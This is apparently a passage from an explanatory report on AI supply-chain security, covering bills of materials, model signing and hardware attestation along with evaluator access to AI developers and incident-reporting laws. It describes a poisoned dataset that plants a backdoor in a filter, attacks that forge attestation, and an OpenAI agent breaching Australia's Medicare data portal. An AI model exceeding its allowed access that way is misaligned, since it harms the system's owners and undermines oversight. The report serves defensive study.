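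In the refund agent example, 40% coverage and no alerts leave a 1.3% chance of a €5 million loss. The chain can prevent the loss by running the agent in a restricted mode, with staff approving every refund. It could also pay to extend its monitoring to all possible compromises. The table shows the most that the extra monitoring would be worth for one year, assuming that an alert would come early enough for the chain to restrict the agent and that the chain wants the lowest average cost.

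| Cost of restricted mode | Best choice now | Best choice with full monitoring | Most that the extra monitoring is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | Restrict, at €5,000 | Restrict whether or not there is an alert, at €5,000 | Nothing |
| €60,000 | Restrict, at €60,000 | Restrict only after an alert, at about €11,000 on average | About €49,000 |
| €200,000 | Accept the risk, at about €64,000 on average | Restrict only after an alert, at about €12,000 on average | About €52,000 |
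| No such mode exists | Accept the risk, at about €64,000 on average | Accept the risk, at about €64,000 on average | Nothing |

In the first row, the precaution is so cheap that the chain should take it even if full monitoring found nothing. In the last row, the chain would learn of the compromise but could do nothing about it. Monitoring is valuable in the two middle rows because the chain would choose differently after an alert than after a year without one.

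These values depend on the 2% starting chance, which the chain doesn't really know. If the restricted mode costs €60,000, the extra monitoring would be worth about €2,700 at a starting chance of 0.1% and about €33,000 at 5%. A chain offered the monitoring for €30,000 should therefore buy it at 2% or 5% but not at 0.1%. It might do better to spend a little first to find out which figure is closer, for example by asking the supplier about past break-ins.

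The calculation leaves out the time staff spend investigating false alarms and the help the logs might give investigators after an attack that the monitoring failed to stop. It also relies on an average, and a small company that a €5 million loss would bankrupt should pay more than the average would justify.

It also covers only one customer. If 1,000 companies used the same supplier and an inspection were worth €49,000 to each, it would be worth €49 million to them together, but none of them would pay €1 million for it alone. Insurers can sometimes solve this by inspecting on behalf of many customers. Trout and colleagues report that by the 1970s insurers of nuclear power stations were rating accident risk with remarkable accuracy, despite having very few accidents to learn from, and credit this partly to extensive on-site inspections. Those insurers knew where every reactor was and could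 send engineers to it. An AI insurer would first have to find out which models its customers use.

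## Bills of materials, signatures and hardware attestation

An insurer that wants to know which models its customers use could ask each of them for a bill of materials, a list that contains whatever its author declares. A digital signature is better evidence on a narrower point, because anyone can use it to check who issued a file and whether the file has changed since. Hardware attestation is signed evidence from a chip about the software or firmware it has loaded, so it can help a defender establish what ran on a machine.

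### The G7's list of ingredients

Many software companies produce bills of materials, which list the components of ordinary programs. When researchers discover a flaw in a library, a company with good lists can search them for every product that uses that library. An AI bill of materials also lists models, datasets and the infrastructure they run on.

The cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, together with the European Commission, agreed on a common version in 2026. ANSSI's *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), a notice from the French agency, announced it on 13 May. The guidance, from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, sets out 50 elements in seven clusters:

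| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | Who made the list, when and with which tool, plus the author's signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system's name, producer and parts, how data moves between them, and what happens to users' data |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, origin, hash, training methods and licence |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's source, content, hash, sensitivity and licence |
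| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software, including firmware, and a link to a list of the hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certifications, security policy and known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Results of security tests, and operating figures such as uptime |

The guidance is voluntary. It creates no standards or legal duties, although some countries' laws may already require parts of the same information.

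Suppose a small company sells the hotel chain a fine-tuned model that sorts guests' reviews. Its entry in the Models cluster might look like this:

| Element | Example entry | Could the hotel chain check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name and identifier | ReviewSort, with a link to its repository | Yes, by following the link |
| Version and timestamp | 2.1, 3 September 2026 | Partly, from the repository's history |
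| Producer | Example Analytics | Only if the company signs its files |
| Description | Sorts hotel reviews; weak on sarcasm; fine-tuned from a public multilingual model | The abilities by testing, the ancestry perhaps by comparing weights |
| Hash value and algorithm | A 64-character SHA-256 value | Yes, by recomputing it |
| Properties | A neural network with 280 million weights | Yes, from the files |
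| Input and output properties | Up to 512 tokens in, "positive" or "negative" out | Yes, by testing |
| Training properties | Supervised fine-tuning on labelled reviews | No |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | The text, but not whether the company had the right to grant it |
| External references | A model card and a research paper | Yes, by reading them |

An AI model's bill of materials should list any earlier models it was built from. If Composer 2 had come with an accurate one, customers would have known from the start that it was based on Kimi.

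A company that uses a hosted model can't compute the model's hash, so the G7 group advises the company to enter the value as unknown. The group considered including an element for a system's autonomy but left it out, partly because countries may treat autonomy differently. A bill of materials for the hotel chain's refund agent could therefore include all 50 elements and still not state that the agent can issue refunds without approval.

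On 29 July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and 17 partner organisations updated the 2021 guidance for ordinary software lists. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds ten elements, including a hash and licence for each component, the list author's signature, and the development stage at which the author made the list. These elements also apply to AI software, so a company would use the G7's elements in addition to them. The update creates no new requirements either, but CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include a software bill of materials in the technical documentation for products with digital elements.

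### What the lists contain in practice

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated AI bills of materials for 97,940 models, about 3% of the 2,942,466 public models they started with. They kept only models with more than 100 downloads, so the results may not apply to less popular or private models. They used a tool from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, which generated each bill of materials from the model's page and files and scored its completeness out of 100.

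The mean score was 54.31, and all scores fell between 46.6 and 68.7. Even the lowest scores look fairly good because the tool awards points for information it can fill in for any model. Every list received the full 20 points for required fields, such as the name of the file format and a serial number. The lists earned an average of only 19.51% of the 30 points available for information from the model card.

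| Information | Share of lists that had it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| Meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Intended use | 0% |

The lists named a dataset 39.35% of the time, while only 7.1% of all Hugging Face models declare one in their labels. This difference is probably because people document popular models better. Lists that linked to a research paper named a dataset 64.93% of the time, compared with 35.35% for the others.

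The lowest figures need more caution. The page for Google's BERT, one of the best-known models on Hugging Face, has a section on intended uses, so a zero across nearly 98,000 lists probably reflects what the tool looks for. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's limitations may affect which fields appear. Those limitations could also partly explain the 0.22% figure, since almost every list had something in the description field but only 211 had more than placeholder text.

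Better tools would fill some of these gaps but would not ensure that the entries are true. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI bill of materials that researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory designed and tried on the laboratory's internal AI platform. The researchers also completed one for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, but many of the questions required information that Meta hadn't published or that nobody outside the company could verify. They recommend giving a source and a level of confidence for each entry, and accepting "Undisclosed by publisher" as an answer.

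The team also concluded that a list of components doesn't show how those components combine to create a weakness. It then moved on to automated tests. In one demonstration, its software blocked a model file from loading after the researchers had changed a single byte of it.

AI bills of materials are still uncommon. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) found few practical tools that could generate them automatically in a standard format. Even bills of materials for ordinary software are unfamiliar to many potential users. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study in which only about half the respondents knew of them.

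### Signing a model

A signature lets a customer check that a model really came from its stated producer. It works like this:

1. The producer computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and any standing instructions.
2. It puts the file names and hashes in a list.
3. It signs the list with a private key, a secret number that only the producer should have.
4. The customer checks the signature with the matching public key, then recomputes the hashes and compares them with the list.

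Changing even one weight changes the file's hash. An attacker could write a new list with the new hash, but couldn't sign it as the producer without the private key. Many projects use Sigstore, a framework for signing software. *Sentry* (2025) explains that a Sigstore signature comes in a bundle with the public key or certificates needed to check it.

NVIDIA signs the models in its public catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that the systems that download and run models still leave signature checking to their operators. The software company Red Hat distributes a tool that can check signatures before a model starts, though an administrator has to set it up. A company that never checks signatures (step 4) gets no protection from the producer's work in steps 1 to 3.

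Producers also have to sign more than a model's weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks that change a model's templates or settings but not its weights, so a signature on the weights alone would still be valid. These attacks fail if the producer signs the whole release and the customer checks all of it before use.

A valid signature also doesn't show whether the producer is honest or secure. A dishonest uploader can sign a backdoored model, and an intruder who steals a private key can sign any file with it. The LiteLLM attackers published through the library's real account, so a signature made automatically during publication might have been valid too.

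### The version people actually run

A signature covers one exact set of files, but developers keep changing their models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that a model needs new hashes and a new signature each time it is fine-tuned or quantised. The largest models exceed a terabyte. At one gigabyte per second, hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

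The bigger problem is that these changes are often made by someone other than the original developer. A developer may sign the original weights, and a volunteer may then publish a 4-bit version that fits on an ordinary computer. The volunteer can sign that version too, but neither signature shows that the 4-bit version is a faithful copy of the original.

An outsider could check by repeating the quantisation and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined how often the published information makes this possible, using the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. They excluded two that had no model file. None of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation exactly. All of them left out the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, for which GGUF has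 no field, and some left out other necessary information as well.

The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced none of the main 4-bit files. When they supplied two missing details, a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of some models, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit.

This is more encouraging than it looks from the zero, because repeating a quantisation can give the same weights, unlike repeating a large training run. Liu and Tsai found a compiler setting that made the results match across all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. If publishers used this setting and disclosed their other inputs, anyone with the original weights could check a quantised model without trusting the person who made it.

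### A signed chain from data to weights

To trace a model back to its training data, a defender needs a signed record of each step, with every record tied to the one before. For a model trained on a cleaned set of images, the first two records might be:

R₁ = signed(hash of raw images, hash of cleaned images, cleaning program)

R₂ = signed(hash of cleaned images, hash of weights, training settings, hash of R₁)

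The defender computes the finished model's hash and finds it in R₂, then checks that the hash of the cleaned images in R₂ matches the one in R₁. If somebody swapped the images between the two steps, the hashes would differ. Nobody can later rewrite R₁ without detection, because R₂ contains the hash of R₁.

These records are only as reliable as the program that writes them. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) protects this program with a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the processor isolates so that even the machine's administrator can't read or change its contents. All three authors work at Intel.

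Atlas runs each step of the pipeline in such an environment and signs the record with a key created there. It adds the records to a log that allows additions but makes any later change detectable. The log also holds approved hashes for data, models and software. Before a step uses a file, Atlas checks the signatures on the file's records, compares the file's hash with the approved one and follows the chain of records back as far as the defender requires.

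Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning two existing models, one of them BERT. Atlas slowed training by less than 8%. The test did not cover pre-training a large model or attesting GPUs. In early 2025, the researchers listed GPU attestation as a remaining difficulty. They also assumed that the log's operator was honest and excluded physical attacks on the hardware.

AIBoMGen, from Ghent University, documents model training without special hardware. A developer submits a dataset, a model and training settings to a platform that someone else runs. The platform trains the model in a locked-down container, hashes all inputs and outputs, and signs both a record of the run and an AI bill of materials. The developer can't log in to the machine or run custom code, which makes it hard for them to falsify the record.

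AIBoMGen took about 0.4 seconds to generate the bill of materials, whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. Hashing a larger dataset would take longer, but probably still only a small fraction of the training time. The restrictions on developers are a much bigger drawback than the added time. AIBoMGen supports only simple classification and prediction tasks in TensorFlow, while leading developers constantly change their training code. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept that isn't ready for production.

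Both systems are research prototypes, and their chains of records begin with the first signed record. If the hotel chain used either one when fine-tuning Qwen, the records would cover its own data and training run, but Alibaba's pre-training would appear only as the hash of a downloaded file.

### How attestation works

Atlas relies on hardware attestation to show that the right program ran in the protected environment. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, two widely available technologies of this kind, protect a whole virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that recent NVIDIA data-centre GPUs can extend this protection to the GPU. Suppose the hotel chain rents a server with both kinds of protection and wants to verify what is running on it before sending any guest data.

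1. **Measurement.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads. The GPU does the same for its own firmware and settings.
2. **Signature.** The chain sends a new random number. The processor puts this number and the measurements in a report and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The GPU signs a separate report with an identity built into the chip. Because the random number is new, nobody can pass off an old report as a current one.
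3. **Comparison.** The chain's own software checks both signatures and compares the measurements with a list of approved values.
4. **Release.** If everything matches, the chain sends the key that unlocks its model and data. If anything differs, it sends nothing.

Someone has to supply the approved values. A software maker can publish the hash of each release, and the chain then has to update its list after every patch. A match shows that the machine loaded the approved software, including any bugs in it. The measurement happens at start-up, so it wouldn't reveal an intruder who later got in through one of those bugs.

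The model's weights are often too large to load at start-up. For attestation to cover them, the approved program must hash the weights when it loads them and refuse any that don't match a signed list. Customers of a hosted model could then get direct evidence of which model they were using, instead of inferring it from the answers with statistical tests. The provider would have to offer attestation, and someone the customers trusted would have to vouch for the approved program.

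Attestation also helps with a problem that Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated, which is that a running model can differ from the file that was checked. The protected environment is designed on the assumption that the rest of the server is hostile, so compromised host software should not be able to change the weights in memory.

### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid ran the same workloads with protection on and off, on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in the technology. With good settings, protection made running models about 1% to 3% slower and training 10% to 13% slower. Some standard set-ups lost 30% to 40% of their speed.

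The slowdown comes from encrypting data sent between the processor and the GPUs, and between the GPUs themselves. The GPUs' own calculations took no longer. Each command to a GPU took about 12 millionths of a second longer, which adds up when a model needs 181 commands for each step of its output. In one test, sending these commands separately made a step take 2.41 times as long as it did without protection, and bundling them reduced this to 1.04 times. Training is harder to speed up because the GPUs have to exchange so much data.

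The tests didn't measure how long attestation itself takes or what happens when many servers work together, so the results are a better guide for a company running a chatbot than for a developer training a model on thousands of machines.

Protection also reduces visibility. NVIDIA's confidential mode switches off detailed tracing of GPU work because a trace could leak the data the mode is supposed to protect. Defenders who use such traces to look for tampering would lose them. The cloud operator also can no longer inspect the customer's memory for malicious software.

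### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections. In 2025, the TEE.fail and Battering RAM attacks used a device placed between a server's memory modules and their slots. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces both attacks to a design in which the processor encrypts identical data at the same memory address the same way every time, leaving patterns an attacker can exploit. A full fix requires new hardware. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also broke attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Intel (2025) responded that such physical attacks remained outside the scope of its protections.

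*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes another device, built from about $159 of parts. It makes a server's memory silently ignore some updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel's system, the researchers used it to give a backdoored virtual machine the attestation report of a legitimate one. Someone with physical access to the server can install the device in minutes and carry out the rest of the attack through software.

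Other attacks published in 2026 needed no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that researchers extracted the root secret behind attestation on AMD's Milan generation of server processors. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes how malicious software on the host could forge valid attestation reports on AMD systems.

A genuine report can also mislead a customer who is connected to the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on an attack that lets a customer check a legitimate server but send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The weakness affected Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, and Edgeless Systems' Contrast,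 both of which were already in use.

The importance of the physical attacks depends on whom the customer distrusts. If the hotel chain uses a reputable cloud provider and mainly fears intruders on the internet, these attacks add little risk, because an intruder would also have to get into a guarded building. The software attacks are more worrying in that case, so the chain should check that its provider has installed the manufacturers' fixes.

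Confidential computing also promises protection from the provider itself, but the provider has physical access to the machines. De Meulemeester and colleagues list others who might get access, including contractors, people who handle the equipment in transit, and governments that can compel a provider to cooperate. A cost of $159 would do little to deter a provider that wanted to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one, although the risk of exposure might.

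*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's attestation gives no evidence of a machine's location. Customers therefore have to trust the provider that a server is in a guarded building, which is what makes the physical attacks difficult.

### A poisoned model that passes every check

A model can be dangerous even if its records are complete and accurate and nobody attacks the hardware. Suppose the maker of the advertisement filter is honest and uses every remedy in this section. It downloads a public dataset in which an attacker has hidden the faint pattern in some images labelled "benign". It trains the classifier on a platform that records every step, then signs the result and publishes a full bill of materials. The website runs the classifier on attested hardware.

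| Check | What the website confirms | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of materials | The entry names the dataset and its source correctly | Pass |
| Dataset hash | The maker trained on exactly the images it downloaded | Pass |
| Training record | The approved program ran with the stated settings | Pass |
| Model signature | Nobody has changed the classifier since the maker signed it | Pass |
| Attestation | Genuine hardware loaded the approved software, which accepted the signed weights | Pass |

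The attacker can still add the pattern to an extremist advertisement and get it past the filter. The statements in the table are all true, but they don't cover whether the images were safe to train on. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a poisoned dataset in a valid format "will evade detection" by AIBoMGen. The website could also run a backdoor scanner, though a clean result would be weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

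The records rule out some of the ways an attacker could have planted the pattern. If an attacker had edited the stored images after the maker hashed them, the hashes would no longer match. If an attacker had tampered with the software that alters images just before training, the records would show an unapproved program. But an attacker could still have contributed poisoned images to the public dataset, so the backdoor stays in the website's threat model.

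The records become much more useful once somebody discovers the poisoning and publishes the dataset's hash. Every company with a complete bill of materials can then search for the hash, find the affected models and take them out of service the same day. About 61% of the bills of materials that Erfan and colleagues generated name no dataset, and a company with such a list would not know that the warning applied to it.

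## What evaluators and governments can see inside AI developers

A company can complete a model's bill of materials only with the information the model's developer discloses. Public authorities depend on developers in much the same way. So do outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, when they want to study something a developer hasn't released. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply most deployments, so their disclosure decisions limit what most other organisations can know.

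### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on what they disclose about their main models. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as disclosing how it acquired training data or how much computing power it used.

Developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, down from 58 in 2024. Changes to some of the indicators may explain part of the fall. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, and the use and effects of their models after release.

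Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave OpenAI a zero for transparency about how it acquires data. OpenAI had disclosed that it trained its o3 and o4-mini models on public internet data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers, but it named no supplier. A customer who read about the Mercor breach could not have used that disclosure to find out whether either model was trained on Mercor's data.

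The index covers released models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that a developer may already be using a newer model internally to help build its successor while the public documents still describe the previous generation. Outsiders can also be exposed to models under test, as Hugging Face was.

### Six evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion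 included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave a METR team "employee-like access" to help close the gap, it said, between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The team's six members work with company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions of sensitive information but can't veto the team's reports, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

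METR had weaker terms for a review that it had agreed to earlier but published five days later. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. The company could have redacted any part of the review or blocked it altogether, but did neither. A right of veto matters even when a company doesn't use it, because readers can't tell how many other reviews were blocked.

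### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or their successors. The team will look at training, testing and use inside the company, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

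Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the terms of its access in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, read their unedited reasoning, and review selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether they get further access. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs.

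Transluce controls its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce found a serious fault in an internal model, that committee would learn of it, but customers and most governments would not.

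OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Security researchers often agree to such a delay, which protects users while a flaw remains unfixed. The benefit depends on how long the delay lasts, because customers keep using the system during it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but worries that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have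 not settled the details.

### What readers of METR's assessment cannot check

On 5 November, METR published its estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the speed-up came from AI doing research work. Brinsa reports that between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training measurements and scores for unreleased models, and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, but did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

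Readers can follow part of the reasoning. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one score, using its own version of an index. In METR's main analysis, this score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark figures alone are therefore compatible with anything from a slight increase in the rate of improvement to almost a tripling.

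METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Readers therefore can't judge how strongly that evidence favours a doubling over, say, 1.3 times the old rate, which would not have surprised METR either. Much of the redacted material could also plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so another evaluator might have reached a different figure from the same documents.

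The cause of the speed-up is equally hard to check. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. On that estimate, a rate that doubled would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and outsiders can't see some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations.

The redacted report is still much better than nothing. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions are not always this heavy. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR reported in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, apart from a few exceptions marked in the text, no further redactions mattered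 to its conclusions.

Access also let METR compare a company's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number but would have given most readers a different impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

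An evaluator can also accept a company's conclusion but reject the argument for it. In February, Anthropic concluded that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found the supporting evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

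### Governments also have to ask

A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR assessment in late November. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that this made METR's work "hard for others to verify" and called it a trade-off.

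The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the details but argued that Anthropic could still show them to a committee in private. This is a good but incomplete answer to the worry about publication, because Anthropic would also have to trust the committee to keep the document secure.

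Governments can test models themselves if developers give them access. The UK's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment, according to a ministerial answer of 3 December in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). The answer doesn't list the models, so MPs can't tell from it which ones the institute hasn't tested. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute.

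After the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister which reporting requirements covered such incidents and whether they were adequate. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), also questioned whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government was not told until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

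At least nine weeks passed between the breach in June and the news of it in September. A defender who doesn't know about a breach can't close the route the intruder used, replace exposed passwords or check whether anyone else got in the same way. Records may also be lost in that time. If a portal kept detailed access logs for only 60 days, the June entries would be gone by September, and its defenders would have to rely on the developer's account of what the agent did.

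The delay was a problem even though the direct effects were small, because nobody in the government could have known in July that they would be small. Hugging Face was better placed because it noticed the break-in to its systems and could respond before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

A developer may give late notice because it took weeks to discover what its agent had done, or because it knew and waited to tell anyone. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery can shorten only the wait between discovery and notice. Discovering the problem sooner requires better monitoring inside the developer.

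### Duties to disclose and report

Three laws require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The table gives their main terms as enacted.

| Law | Developers with the main duties | Security | Deadline for reporting incidents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Must protect the model and its physical infrastructure | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
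| California's SB 53 | Those that use more than 10²⁶ training operations and have annual revenue above $500 million | Must publish how they protect unreleased weights | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Must publish a safety framework that covers security | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

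The EU duties began to apply in August 2025, and from August 2026 the Act allowed the European Commission to impose fines for breaking them. A voluntary code of practice sets more exact deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so its 72-hour deadline did not apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

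These laws would not necessarily have given Australia an earlier warning. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a breach with minor direct effects would probably not qualify. Even when an incident qualifies, the report goes to California officials. The law's incident rules don't require the developer to tell the organisation whose system its agent entered, although privacy laws or contracts may.

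In the United States, Anthropic and other companies have also made voluntary promises to the federal government. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may start work before they know what standard to apply.

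OpenAI presents its four pilots as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If so, a company can satisfy the accord while choosing its own evaluators and controlling their access. Some experts told Reuters that, without legislation and agreed standards, developers could dictate how outsiders examine them.

### How much should developers disclose?

Some details, such as a map of the network that holds a model's weights or a description of an unrepaired flaw, would clearly help attackers, and customers can judge most risks without them. Trade secrets are also a legitimate concern, and in White's letter the commercial argument overlaps with a safety argument. If faster AI development is dangerous, publishing methods for speeding it up could increase the danger.

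Sharing secrets with evaluators gives attackers more places to steal them from. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models. It also reported that in May attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information. If each organisation holding a secret had an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a year, sharing it among 20 organisations would raise the yearly risk of a leak from 1% to about 18%.

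Secrecy harms everyone who depends on an AI developer. A hotel chain can't decide how far to trust a model, a government can't prepare for one it doesn't know exists, and an insurer can't estimate how many customers a single flaw would affect.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that even better evaluators would lack a settled way to measure whether an advanced AI might try to escape human control, because researchers have not yet found one. When a company reports good scores on tests of its model's behaviour, training may simply have taught the model to do well on those tests. An auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accountants already agree on the rules, but AI researchers are still working out theirs and need evidence they can argue about in public.

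This argument is strong for evidence about how models behave and much weaker for details of a company's defences. Other researchers need transcripts and test methods to repeat a finding, but not the layout of a server room. Evidence about the speed of AI research is a hard case. One person with experience of the laboratories told Reuters that what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk.

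Tiered disclosure tries to limit the damage on both sides by giving different readers different amounts of detail. A workable version might look like this:

| Reader | What a developer could provide |
|---|---|
| The public | Test methods and results, the general level of security, and the subject and reason for each redaction |
| Customers | Exact model versions, the names of suppliers, and prompt notice of incidents that affect them |
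| Evaluators | Transcripts, internal measurements and access to unreleased models |
| Regulators and legislative committees | Evaluators' unredacted findings, in confidence |

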